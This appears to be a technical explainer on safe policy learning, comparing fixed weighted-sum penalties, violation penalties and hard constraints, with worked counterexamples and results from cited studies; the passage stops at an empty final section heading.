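# Soft penalties and hard constraints in safe policy learning, and constraints that can be evaluated but not differentiated

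## Policies, losses and safety limits

In machine learning, a policy is a function that maps what a system observes to what it does. A drone's policy maps distance readings to motor commands, and a language model's policy maps a conversation to the next piece of text. The function is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it performs some task well. In safe policy learning, the behaviour must also stay within a safety limit. Engineers generally either add a penalty for unsafe behaviour to the quantity that training minimises, or state the limit separately and reject whatever breaks it. Some limits are harder to train for because a crash simulator, a test suite or a human reviewer can judge a policy without indicating how its weights should change.

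### A limit and a price

The task loss L(θ) measures how badly a policy with weights θ performs its task. Its gradient ∇L(θ) gives the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and a gradient step moves the weights a short distance downhill: θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where η is a small positive step size. Training repeats this step many times. In reinforcement learning, where a policy improves by acting and receiving rewards, the loss is computed from rollouts, which are runs of the policy from a starting state, in simulation or in the world. The loss is typically the negative of the average reward over many rollouts.

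A constraint function g(θ) represents a safety limit, and the policy meets that limit when g(θ) ≤ 0. A policy that meets every limit is feasible, and all such policies form the feasible set. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) put seven common safety formulations into this form. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) use this form to train a humanoid robot and a small drone, and estimate both the loss and the constraint from rollouts.

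Part of the safety cost in *Lightweight Safe Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End UAV Navigation* (2026) depends on how far the drone is from an obstacle. This part is zero when the drone is at or beyond the safe distance, and otherwise it is the shortfall divided by the safe distance. If the safe distance is two metres, the cost is 0 at three metres, 0.25 at one and a half metres, 0.5 at one metre and 1 on contact. C(θ) is the sum of these costs over a flight, averaged over many flights. If the operator allows an average of at most d per flight, then g(θ) = C(θ) − d.

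The constrained problem is now

minimise L(θ) subject to g(θ) ≤ 0,

and the simplest penalised problem is

minimise L(θ) + c·g(θ), for some fixed weight c ≥ 0.

*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) contrasts the constrained and penalised problems. In the constrained problem, a policy that breaks the limit is inadmissible whatever its task loss, whereas the penalised problem rules out no policy. The operator's budget d also has no effect on which policy minimises the penalised total, because g(θ) is C(θ) − d and the budget therefore adds the same constant, −c·d, for every policy. An engineer who picks c sets the trade-off between task performance and safety, but learns only after training what level of safety results.

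A large penalty does not change this. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a policy that may still choose a collision with a 100-point penalty if the expected reward elsewhere is greater. With that penalty, a shortcut with a one per cent chance of a crash has an expected penalty of one point, so it is worth taking if it saves two points of flight time. An optimiser that favours the shortcut is minimising the loss correctly.

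### What "soft" and "hard" refer to

The research literature has no settled use for "soft" and "hard", though people usually call the penalised problem soft and the constrained one hard. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes soft from hard constraints by what the limit permits. A soft constraint caps the number of crashes per run, while a hard one forbids crashing into pedestrians at all. *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes them by whether the method alters the policy's actions during exploration. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reserves "hard" for guarantees that cover both learning and deployment. In *Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers* (2022), the hard constraint is a cap on the probability of failure, and the soft barrier is a learned function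 that steers the policy away from danger. The method offers no deterministic guarantee.

Much of the confusion goes away if one asks separately whether a safety limit is a requirement, how training enforces it, and whether the deployed policy stays within it.

Whether a limit is a requirement or a preference is a decision about the application that no algorithm can make. Ramirez and colleagues put this decision before any choice of method. A smooth ride is usually a preference, because most operators would trade some smoothness for speed and any sharp threshold would be arbitrary. If a regulator or a customer has fixed a threshold, the engineer cannot make that kind of trade. The term "hard constraint" is most useful for this second kind of limit, which no accepted solution may break, however much a violation would improve task performance.

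Training can penalize unsafe behaviour with a fixed weight, adjust that weight as it goes, or replace each unsafe action with a nearby safe one. Any of these mechanisms can be used for either a preference or a requirement. For example, a manufacturer may strictly enforce a preference for comfort by capping acceleration at the motor. A requirement can also be pursued with a fixed penalty, which is much more worrying.

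A policy trained under a limit may still break it in use. Wachi and colleagues distinguish methods that guarantee safety during training from methods that guarantee it only once training has converged. In their table, most of the best-known algorithms for limits on expected cost guarantee neither, and only one of those that learn by interacting with their environment, DOPE, guarantees both. Even a proof about the training process applies only to the conditions of training. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a model can satisfy its constraint on the training data and break it on new data, though they rightly add that penalties have the same weakness. Bista concludes that deployment also needs monitoring and conservative fallback policies, because there will be disturbances that the model of the environment left out.

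### What a limit can bound

To turn a rule like "keep your distance" into a constraint function, someone has to choose which quantity the limit applies to. The usual choices differ a great deal in what they allow.

The most common choice bounds the expected total cost. Its setting is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, and a reward for each step. The constrained version adds a cost c(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a budget d. The policy must satisfy

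E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d,

where E is the average over rollouts, t counts the steps, and the discount factor γ, at most 1, gives later costs less weight. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) offers the example of an electric car whose energy use must not exceed its battery charge before it reaches a charging station. Wachi and colleagues explain the popularity of this form by its convenience: the cost has the same mathematical structure as the reward, so the tools that estimate and improve one also work on the other.

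A second choice is to bound the probability of violation. The policy must stay inside a safe set of states for the whole rollout with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ might be one in a thousand. This constraint does not limit how long the remaining rollouts spend outside the set or how severe their violations are.

A limit can also apply to the cost at every step, so that c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ ξ at each t with probability one, for some threshold ξ. A rule that a car must never leave its lane has this form, and staying in the lane earlier in a drive does not offset leaving it later.

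The strictest form of safety limit must hold even in the worst case. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) describes its use in robust control, where the designer specifies a bounded set of disturbances, such as gusts of wind or errors in the vehicle model, and the controller must respect the limit under all of them, however unlikely. The guarantee doesn't cover disturbances outside the set, such as a stronger gust.

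Some arithmetic shows how far apart these are. Suppose an operator limits average harm to 0.01 per flight. A policy that causes harm of size 1 in one flight out of a hundred and none in the others has an average of 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.01. It meets the limit exactly, and over ten thousand flights it causes a hundred accidents. Two other policies have the same average:

| Policy | Average harm per flight | Share of flights with harm above 0.05 | Largest harm in any flight |
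|---|---|---|---|
| Harm of 0.01 in every flight | 0.01 | 0% | 0.01 |
| Harm of 1 in one flight per 100 | 0.01 | 1% | 1 |
| Harm of 100 in one flight per 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.01% | 100 |

All three policies meet the limit on average harm. If the operator instead requires that harm exceed 0.05 in at most 0.5% of flights, the middle policy fails and the other two pass, including the one with by far the largest accident, because this requirement limits how often harm exceeds 0.05, not by how much. Only the first policy meets a cap of 0.05 at every step. To pass a worst-case test too, its harm would have to stay under the cap in every disturbance the designer had listed, including those that did not occur in the flights behind the table.

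Averaging over time similarly hides violations. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) replaces the requirement to stay safe throughout a run with a requirement on the average probability of being safe at each step, and notes that meeting the average requirement is necessary but not sufficient for meeting the original one. If a drone is safe with probability 0.99 at each of 100 steps, and the steps are independent, its probability of staying safe for the whole flight is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

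An engineer can still enforce a limit on a probability by limiting an average, with some loss of performance. The probability that a rollout ever enters an unsafe state is never larger than the expected number of steps it spends in one, so a cap of δ on the expected number also caps the probability at δ. Wachi and colleagues call this a conservative approximation, and it can be very conservative. A policy that enters the unsafe region in one flight out of a hundred and stays there for 20 steps has an expected count of 0.2. A cap of 0.01 on the count would rule it out, although it meets a one per cent limit on probability.

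The choice also determines what testing can establish. Rollouts can estimate averages and probabilities, but the error shrinks slowly. In the analysis by Mestres and colleagues, halving the tolerated error takes four times as many rollouts. About 300 flights without a violation are enough to rule out a violation rate above 1% with 95% confidence. In general, no number of such flights can prove that a limit holds at every step or in the worst case. Guaranteeing this requires an argument from the structure of the system or a mechanism that blocks violations.

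One machine may face several of these limits at once. Bista describes drones that relay network traffic. They must avoid collisions at every moment, keep network delay within statistical limits over a window of time, and maintain a battery reserve over the whole mission. A single scalar reward cannot cleanly express all three requirements.

### Where a recent review places the methods

Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, survey methods that use two tools from control theory. A Lyapunov function is an energy-like quantity whose decrease shows that a system is settling toward its target. A barrier function defines a safe region, and a condition on its rate of change keeps the system inside it. The review arranges the methods on a continuum from hard to soft. The hardest are filters that check each action against a barrier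 condition and make the smallest correction that satisfies it. The softest are reward shaping, which adds safety terms to the reward, and Lagrangian methods, which raise a penalty weight while the limit is broken. A filter with some slack falls between them. It enforces the barrier condition strictly when a safe correction exists and only penalizes violations when none does.

Kushwaha and Biron recommend hard constraints where a single violation would be catastrophic, such as collisions in autonomous driving, attitude limits in aerospace and voltage limits in power systems. These constraints require an accurate model, an available correction whenever the filter has to intervene, and some tolerance for overcautious behaviour. They recommend soft methods for exploration in simulation, for limits that encode preferences, and for violations from which the system can recover, such as slightly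 excessive speed. They advise combining the two, with soft shaping during training and a hard filter once the policy acts.

The review and Ramirez and colleagues judge Lagrangian methods by different criteria, which is why their conclusions seem to conflict. The review ranks mechanisms by how firmly they enforce limits at each moment, and a Lagrangian method allows violations while its weight adjusts. Ramirez and colleagues recommend these methods for non-negotiable requirements because they keep the limit in the training problem.

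The review reports violation rates at or near zero in deployment for hard filters, against 1 to 10% for reward shaping, on tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart and flying a simulated quadrotor in two dimensions. It also reports that filtering cut the experience needed for training by 30 to 60% on an inverted pendulum and a car-following task. These figures deserve some caution because they come from a handful of studies with different tasks and different definitions of a violation, and Kushwaha and Biron say that a direct comparison is generally not possible. The near-zero rates were also measured on systems simple enough for someone to build the filter, which typically requires a model of how the system moves and the derivatives of the barrier function along that motion. A limit that can be checked only by running a simulator or asking a reviewer does not provide that model or those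 derivatives.

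## Adding the constraint to the loss with a fixed weight

An engineer who has no model of the system cannot build a filter, but can still train on the penalised loss L(θ) + c·g(θ). This is called a fixed weighted sum because the weight c stays the same throughout training. If there are several limits, each gets its own weight. The term c·g(θ) stays in the loss even when the policy meets the limit, so training keeps pushing a safe policy to become safer, even if it then does the task somewhat worse.

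The method is popular mainly because it fits the software that people already use. A backward pass through a neural network computes the slope of the loss with respect to every network weight. Because the weighted sum is a single number, one backward pass yields its whole gradient, ∇L(θ) + c∇g(θ), which any standard optimiser can use. Ramirez and colleagues point out that the method requires only that the problem be differentiable, and that a training step takes about as much computation as one without a constraint. Such weighted sums are common in machine learning. Degrave and Korshunova, in *Why are machine learning algorithms hard to tune?* (2021), find them in weight decay, which discourages large network weights, and in reinforcement learning, where many environments add up the rewards for partial goals.

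### When one weight is enough

The weighted sum is well justified if the loss and the constraint are both convex. A convex function is bowl-shaped, so a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph.

Suppose we want to minimise the loss (x − 2)² subject to x ≤ 1, where the single number x stands in for all the network weights. The loss is lowest at x = 2, which breaks the limit, so the best permitted value is x = 1. At that point the loss has slope −2 and the constraint function g(x) = x − 1 has slope 1. Weighting the constraint by c = 2 makes the slopes cancel, so the sum (x − 2)² + 2(x − 1) is flat at x = 1. The sum is an upward-opening parabola, which is flat only at its lowest point, so minimising it gives the constrained solution.

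The weight at which the slopes cancel is the optimal multiplier, λ*. Ramirez and colleagues' general proof follows the same steps. At the constrained solution θ*, ∇L(θ*) + λ*∇g(θ*) = 0. Because L and g are convex and λ* is non-negative, L + λ*g is also convex, so θ* minimizes it. The multiplier also measures how fast the best achievable loss falls as the limit loosens. In the example, loosening the limit from 1 to 1.01 lowers that loss by about 0.02, twice the change in the limit.

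Engineers rarely know λ* in advance, because finding it usually means solving the constrained problem. In this example, a wrong guess is easy to correct because the minimiser of the sum, 2 − c/2, changes smoothly with c. Setting c = 1 gives 1.5, which breaks the limit, and c = 3 gives 0.5, which is more cautious than necessary. A few more tries would find the right value. But neural-network training is rarely convex, and without convexity there may be no value of c for which minimising the sum solves the constrained problem.

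### A problem that no weight solves

Ramirez and colleagues adapt a counterexample from Degrave and Korshunova:

minimise cos x over 0 ≤ x ≤ π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε,

where ε is some number between 0 and 1. On this interval sin x rises from 0 to 1 while cos x falls from 1 to 0. The limit therefore permits every x from 0 to arcsin ε, and the loss is lowest at the right-hand end of that range. The constrained solution is x* = arcsin ε, with a loss of √(1 − ε²). If ε = 0.5, then x* = π/6, or about 0.52, and the loss is 0.87.

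The weighted sum is P(x) = cos x + c·sin x. Its second derivative, −cos x − c·sin x, is negative throughout the interior of the interval, so P is concave and its minimum can only be at one of the ends, where P(0) = 1 and P(π/2) = c. If c < 1, the minimiser is x = π/2, where sin x = 1 and the limit is broken whatever ε is. If c > 1, the minimiser is x = 0, which is feasible but has a loss of 1, the highest on the interval. At c = 1 the two ends tie, so no weight makes arcsin ε the minimiser.

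With ε = 0.5, the numbers are as follows:

| Weight c | Sum at x = 0 | Sum at x = π/6 (the constrained solution) | Sum at x = π/2 | Minimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.12 | 0.5 | π/2, infeasible |
| 0.577 | 1 | 1.15 | 0.577 | π/2, infeasible |
| 0.99 | 1 | 1.36 | 0.99 | π/2, infeasible |
| 1.01 | 1 | 1.37 | 1.01 | 0, needlessly cautious |
| 2 | 1 | 1.87 | 2 | 0, needlessly cautious |

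The weight 0.577 is the optimal multiplier, which here equals ε/√(1 − ε²). The slopes cancel at π/6, as they did in the convex example, but here that point, the constrained solution, has the highest sum in the interval. In a follow-up post, Degrave and Korshunova warn against the common practice of computing the optimal multiplier and then holding it fixed, because gradient descent can end up ignoring the limit.

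The outcome also depends on where training starts, since gradient descent only moves downhill. Runs that start to the left of the top of the dome, at x = arctan c, end at 0, and runs that start to the right end at π/2. With c = 0.577, a run from x = 0.4 ends at 0, even though the sum is lowest at π/2. Changing c moves the dividing point, but runs still end at either 0 or π/2.

A graph with the loss on one axis and the constraint value on the other shows why. As x goes from 0 to π/2, the point (cos x, sin x) traces a quarter circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Lower is better for both quantities, so the origin is ideal. Points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line whose slope depends on c, and minimising the sum means sliding this line toward the origin as far as it can go while still touching the curve. The quarter circle bulges away from the origin, so the last point the line touches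 is always an endpoint. If the curve bent toward the origin instead, the last point would lie along the bend, and changing c would move it smoothly.

A real trade-off curve may sag in some places and bulge outward in others, and no fixed weight can reach the solutions on the outward bulges. The engineer would need to know the curve around a particular limit to tell whether it falls on a bulge, and, as Ramirez and colleagues note, that means solving the constrained problem first.

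### Whether this happens to policies

Ramirez and colleagues use this example to argue more broadly that a fixed weighted sum is often the wrong default for a non-negotiable requirement. There may be no weight that gives the constrained solution, finding a usable weight can take many training runs, and a weight lets people relax the requirement without saying so. They also present objections to their position, including that fixed penalties often work well enough.

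The cosine problem has one variable and an unusually awkward shape, and problems like it may not occur in policy learning, partly because policies can randomise. Suppose each run uses x = π/2 with probability ε and x = 0 otherwise. With ε = 0.5, the average of sin x is 0.5, which meets the limit on average, and the average loss is also 0.5, well below the 0.87 of the best single x. The loss is lower because mixing the two endpoints replaces the bulging trade-off curve between sin x and the loss with a straight line. Randomising doesn't help if the limit applies to every run, because half of the runs break it by the largest possible amount.

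Even for limits on averages, a straight trade-off curve causes a different problem. At the weight that matches the slope of the line, every point on it scores the same, and at any other weight one of the ends scores best. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a small monitoring task in which this matters. An agent moves between a base and two regions. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can either stay or return to the base. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. An agent that chooses between its two available moves with equal probability spends a third of its time in each place, which is optimal.

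If fixed rewards replace the two requirements, a step at the base earns 1 and a step in a region earns a constant chosen in advance. If the regions have different rewards, the best policy spends too little time in the one with the lower reward. If both rewards are the same and below 1, the best policy returns to the base every second step, which leaves only half of its time for two regions that together need two thirds. If both are the same and above 1, the agent enters one region and never leaves. If both are exactly 1, all policies score equally, including those that never visit one of the regions, so training does not favor the right policy.

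This happens even though the problem has no duality gap, so with the right weights the best weighted score equals the best score in the constrained problem. An engineer can therefore know the correct weights and the best achievable score and still not get the correct policy. The monitoring task is a stronger example than the cosine one because it is a recognisable robot job and its limits are ordinary limits on averages.

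The evidence from large networks is less conclusive. In *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization*, Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers with a constraint on density, the share of a network's units that remain active. When they used a fixed weight on density and raised it between runs, one network stayed more than 80% dense over several orders of magnitude, then dropped suddenly to below 40%. An outward bulge in the trade-off curve would produce this jump, but so would a curve without a bulge if density were very sensitive to the weight. In a smaller network, they did find a weight that gave the density they wanted.

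### The cost of finding a weight

Even when a suitable weight exists, finding it can take several training runs. Ramirez and colleagues repeated the experiment on the smaller network, which classifies handwritten digits, and required a density of at most 50%. They first tried a weight of 0.001, which gave a density of 84.5%, and a weight of 1, which gave 25.3%. They then searched by bisection, each time trying the midpoint (on a logarithmic scale) of the range that still contained the target. Five more runs gave densities of 68.1%, 54.2%, 39.0%, 46.9% and finally 50.5%, which was within their tolerance of one percentage point. The search took seven complete training runs, compared with at least six for Gallego-Posada and colleagues.

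A method that adjusts the weight during training can reach the target in a single run. Ramirez and colleagues measured an increase in training time from 8.17 to 8.30 minutes (1.6%) on a sparsity task and from 5.40 to 5.68 seconds (5.2%) on a small classification task. Both increases are about as large as the ordinary variation between runs, or smaller. Seven sparsity runs with fixed weights would take about 57 minutes, so searching for a fixed weight adds far more time than adjusting the weight during training.

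The digit experiment is weaker evidence against fixed weights than it looks. Ramirez and colleagues say that overshooting the sparsity target reduced performance, but training accuracy was between 99.96% and 100% in all seven runs, including the one with a density of only 25.3%. An engineer who needed a density of at most 50% could have stopped after the second run. The model Ramirez and colleagues ended with has a density of 50.5%, which is slightly over the limit.

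Overshooting reduces accuracy more in harder tasks. When Gallego-Posada and colleagues trained a larger network on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the error on held-out images rose from 24.7% at a density of about 90% to 29.7% at about 30%. An engineer who set a 90% limit but ended up at 30% would lose five percentage points of accuracy that the limit didn't require losing.

Ramirez and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on 400 points, half from each of two classes, and required its average predicted probability for one class to be at least 70%. They tried twenty fixed weights between 0 and 100, and none came within a percentage point of the target. A weight of 1 gave 54%, and the next weight, 2.15, gave 75%. The adaptive method came within a point for fifteen of the twenty step sizes they tried, with its weight settling at about 1.83. That value lies between 1 and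 2.15, so a finer search would probably have found a fixed weight that worked. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the result is sensitive to the choice of fixed weight, but only weak evidence that no fixed weight can meet the target.

*An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) also finds that results in control tasks depend crucially on the weight, which sets the trade-off between reward and safety cost. In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024), an agent had to follow the demand for power while keeping two temperatures within limits. Fixed weights of 0.1 and 0.2 led to large violations. With larger fixed weights, the agent still broke the limits more often, and by more, than with a weight that the algorithm learned during training.

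The weight is hard to choose partly because it has no meaning on its own. It converts units of the constraint into units of the loss, so an engineer who switches from measuring distance in metres to centimetres has to divide the weight by a hundred to keep the same trade-off. A value that works for one network or task may fail on another. Having several limits makes the choice harder because their weights interact. With five candidate values for each weight, three limits give 125 combinations, and Gallego-Posada and colleagues set 48 separate density limits in some of their ImageNet runs. The limit is much easier to carry over, since "at most 50%" means the same thing for any network.

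Ramirez and colleagues accept two arguments for fixed penalties, that moderate tuning is often enough and that constrained training is harder to get right. Adaptive weights have their own settings to tune, and they can oscillate. On the cosine problem, the simplest adaptive method either circles the solution or gets stuck at an end of the interval, and it reaches the solution, arcsin ε, only when its updates are damped. The comparison of one run with seven therefore assumes that the adaptive method works the first time. Searching over fixed weights is reasonable for a single limit and a model that trains in minutes, but hard to defend when each run takes days or there are dozens of limits.

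### How a requirement becomes negotiable

Ramirez and colleagues' more fundamental objection is that a fixed weight changes what the engineer has asked for. To relax a constraint, someone has to change a stated number, for example by raising the permitted rate of unsafe answers from 0 to 1%, and other people on the team can see the change and object. Lowering c in a weighted sum has the same effect but looks like routine tuning. In their example, a language model that is supposed to produce no unsafe responses ends up producing a few in exchange for being slightly more helpful, without anyone having to propose that exchange. A team can likewise let a classifier's fairness gap widen to gain accuracy, and then report only the accuracy.

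This criticism doesn't apply when the quantity reflects a preference rather than a requirement, as Ramirez and colleagues agree. Weight decay is an obvious example, because people want network weights to be small but no particular size is unacceptable.

For genuine requirements, the argument is right about the loss function but applies less to how an organisation works. A team can write the limit into its release criteria, train with whatever loss it likes, and reject any policy that fails. The bisection search worked this way, since its target stayed at 50% while the weight changed, and each run only produced a candidate. A weight is dangerous mainly when it is the only record of the requirement. The team would need such a check after constrained training too, because a policy that meets the limit in training may not meet it in use.

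Ramirez and colleagues make these criticisms only of sums that always include the constraint function. They explicitly exempt classical penalty methods, which penalise only the amount by which a policy breaks the limit, and regard them as principled ways to solve the constrained problem. With such a penalty, unlike with a fixed weighted sum, tightening the limit from 50% to 40% changes the goal of training, because policies between the two levels now incur a penalty.

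## Penalties that act only when the limit is broken

A violation penalty charges a policy only for the amount by which it breaks the limit. This amount is max(0, g(θ)), which is zero for every feasible policy and equals g(θ) for all others. Feasible policies therefore compete on task loss alone, as they do not under a fixed weighted sum. The two usual forms, each with a fixed weight ρ, are

quadratic: minimise L(θ) + ρ·max(0, g(θ))²

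linear: minimise L(θ) + ρ·max(0, g(θ)).

### The shape of the penalty

Take the earlier convex example: minimise (x − 2)² subject to x ≤ 1. The constrained solution is x = 1 and the optimal multiplier is 2. With a quadratic penalty, the total above the limit is (x − 2)² + ρ(x − 1)². Its slope, 2(x − 2) + 2ρ(x − 1), is zero at

x = 1 + 1/(1 + ρ),

which is over the limit for every finite ρ. With a linear penalty, the slope above the limit is 2(x − 2) + ρ, or ρ − 2 just past x = 1. If ρ is at least 2, crossing the limit never lowers the total, so the minimiser is exactly 1.

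| Weight | Minimiser, fixed weighted sum | Minimiser, quadratic penalty | Minimiser, linear penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.33 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 9 | −2.5 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 99 | −47.5 | 1.01 | 1 |

The quadratic penalty has zero slope at the limit, where the loss is still falling at a rate of 2, so breaking the limit slightly always lowers their sum. The linear penalty has a kink at the limit and rises at its full rate from there. It is an exact penalty, meaning that at some finite weight the minimiser of the loss plus the penalty solves the constrained problem.

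In a convex problem that has an optimal multiplier, any linear penalty weight above the multiplier works. An engineer therefore needs only a generous upper estimate of the multiplier, whereas the weighted sum needed its exact value. Training against a slightly stricter limit can also correct a quadratic penalty. With ρ = 9, requiring x ≤ 0.89 brings the minimiser back to 1. But the right margin is the multiplier divided by 2ρ, so the engineer must again estimate the multiplier fairly precisely.

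### Why the weight may have to exceed the multiplier

A linear violation penalty with weight ρ can solve the cosine problem (minimise cos x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ 0.5), which no fixed weighted sum could. Up to x = π/6 the penalty is zero and the loss falls to √3/2, or about 0.87. Beyond that point the total is concave, so its lowest value is at one end of the remaining range. At π/2 the loss is 0 and the violation is 0.5, for a total of ρ/2. The constrained solution, π/6, therefore has the lowest total when ρ is greater than √3, or about 1.73, and ties with π/2 when ρ is exactly √3.

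This threshold is three times the multiplier of 0.577, because the multiplier reflects only very small violations. To rule out every violation, the weight has to match the largest saving in task loss per unit of violation anywhere outside the feasible set. In the convex example, the saving per unit is 2 − v for a violation of size v. It is largest for the smallest violations, so a weight equal to the multiplier is enough. In the cosine problem, the saving per unit rises from 0.577 near the limit to 1 at x = π/3 and 1.73 at π/2, so a weight based only on the slopes near the solution will be too low.

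Even with a sufficient weight, gradient descent may not reach the lowest point of the penalised total. The total rises from x = π/6 to a peak at x = arctan ρ, then falls towards π/2, which remains a local minimum at every finite weight. Runs that start beyond the peak, which is at 1.11 for ρ = 2 and 1.47 for ρ = 10, end at π/2.

Some problems have no finite threshold. If we minimise −x subject to x² ≤ 0, the only feasible point is 0, but moving from 0 to a small positive x lowers the objective by x and violates the limit by only x². A linear penalty with weight ρ puts the minimiser at 1/(2ρ), which is slightly over the limit however large ρ is. The quadratic penalty creates the same difficulty in ordinary problems, because it is a linear penalty on the squared violation.

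Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022) applied the linear penalty to policy training in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, P3O, adds the estimated violation to the loss of PPO, a standard algorithm that restricts how far each update moves the policy. They state that the penalised and constrained updates have the same solutions if the weight is at least as large as the largest multiplier. The proof assumes that the constrained solution minimises the weighted sum formed with the optimal multipliers. This assumption fails in the cosine problem, where a weight of 1, well above the multiplier, still gives π/2. It is more reasonable for limits on averages when policies can randomise freely, because there is then no duality gap. For a particular neural network, the multiplier is best treated as a lower bound on the weight.

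P3O nevertheless did well in simulation. In one task, a four-legged robot earned reward for running in a circle that extended beyond the safe region, with a cost limit of 50. P3O earned an average reward of 254 at a cost of 46. PPO with an adaptive multiplier earned 190 at a cost of 28, and the best of the three competing methods earned 232 at a cost of 35. Much of P3O's advantage here probably comes from using more of the permitted cost. In a task of collecting apples while avoiding bombs, P3O earned 4.57, compared with 3.49 for the best competitor, but its average cost of 0.51 exceeded the limit of 0.5. With five runs per method, that difference is well within the noise.

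A violation penalty also solves the monitoring task of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, in which all policies tied at the correct fixed weights. Suppose the agent must spend a third of its time in each of the two regions, and its score is its share of time at the base minus twice its total shortfall in the regions. The right policy scores 1/3. Returning to the base every second step scores 1/2 − 2 × 1/6 = 1/6, and staying in one region forever scores −2/3. However, no fixed reward per step can express this score, because the shortfall depends on the agent's long-run behaviour. In training, the penalty acts as a weight on each region that is 2 while the region is short of time and 0 otherwise.

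### Penalising failure in control tasks

Some limits permit no violation at all, such as a rule that a robot must never fall. The constraint function is then the risk of failure. Risk can't be negative, so the amount of violation equals the risk itself, and the linear violation penalty is the same as the fixed weighted sum. Both subtract a fixed number of points p when the robot fails. Engineers have long done this as a rule of thumb, and Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, work out when it is sound.

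A value function gives the best total reward that a policy can collect from each state, with later rewards discounted. Massiani and colleagues call it safe if every policy that is optimal for it avoids failure whenever failure is avoidable, and also solves the constrained problem. A state is recoverable if some controller can avoid failure forever from it, and doomed if none can, as when a car is too close to a wall to brake in time. Their theorem covers deterministic systems with bounded rewards in which every doomed state leads to failure within some fixed time T, whatever the controller does. In these systems, every penalty above some finite threshold gives a safe value function.

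The argument compares the best doomed outcome with the worst recoverable one. Let τ be the agent's time horizon, so that a reward received after time t counts for e^(−t/τ) of its face value. Let R be the highest reward per unit of time in any doomed state. A doomed agent collects at most Rτ(1 − e^(−T/τ)) and then pays at least p·e^(−T/τ). Let V be the lowest value that the best safe policy has in any recoverable state. Entering a doomed state is never worthwhile if

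p > (Rτ − V)·e^(T/τ) − Rτ.

The exponential matters most in practice. A short-sighted agent discounts a delayed failure almost to nothing, so the penalty has to grow to compensate.

Massiani and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a shelf. It loses a point per unit of time until it reaches the far end, and gains a point per unit of time while falling off the near end. With a horizon of 1 and a shelf that takes 5 units of time to cross, their formula gives a threshold of about 4.4 if the fall takes 1 unit of time and 295 if it takes 5. Lengthening the horizon to 5 lowers the threshold for the longer fall from 295 to 17. Another remedy is to penalise the robot as soon as failure is unavoidable, which here means when it leaves the shelf instead of when it hits the ground.

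The size of the penalty needed also depends on the task reward. In a simulated satellite problem, any positive penalty was enough when the only reward was for reaching a stable orbit. When the satellite earned a point per step for being near the right altitude at any speed, the threshold was 111, because it could collect reward even on a trajectory that was bound to fail. Deducting reward for speed and thrust raised the threshold to 136, because continuing from some recoverable states then became worse than failing quickly.

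*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) makes the same comparison for an agent that acts in discrete steps and receives a penalty C at every step after failing. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent discounts future rewards by 10% per step, C must exceed 1/0.9^H − 1, where H is the longest possible delay before failure, in steps. This threshold is 1.9 when H is 10 and 7.2 when H is 20.

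The theorem does not cover random outcomes, such as the one per cent chance of a crash on Bista's shortcut. Massiani and colleagues expect it to extend to random disturbances if some controller can stay safe under all of them. *ROSARL* (2023) has a more modest goal for environments where failure may be unavoidable. It seeks the smallest penalty whose optimal policies minimise the probability of failure, whatever the task rewards are, and relates that penalty to how much control the agent has and how long it can take to move between states.

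If the operator permits a small risk of failure, a fixed penalty per failure no longer works. Massiani and colleagues give an example in which only one penalty value makes the right policy optimal, and at that value all policies score equally, including one that always fails. Penalizing only the risk above the permitted level would break the tie, as it does in the monitoring task.

Under smooth dynamics, the formula may give no finite penalty. In the usual model of a balancing pole, for example, a pole just past the point of recovery can take arbitrarily long to fall, so there is no maximum delay T. *Penalty-Uniform Localization for State-Constrained Policy Iteration* (Kim, Jang and Kim, 2026) studies smooth systems that are penalized according to their distance outside a permitted region. As the penalty grows, the optimal value converges to that of the constrained problem, but at any finite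 penalty the system may still leave the region. A brief excursion stays near the boundary and so incurs very little penalty, much like a small violation under a quadratic penalty.

Common training methods can also undo the guarantee. Many algorithms use entropy regularisation, which encourages exploration by adding a bonus for varied actions. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) shows that with this bonus, no finite penalty exactly recovers the constrained problem, because the policy gives every action some probability. For example, with two actions and a bonus weight of 1, an agent picks an action that is five points worse about 0.7% of the time. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty is enough when a neural network represents the policy, since adjusting the network for one state changes its behaviour in others.

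### What a large weight costs

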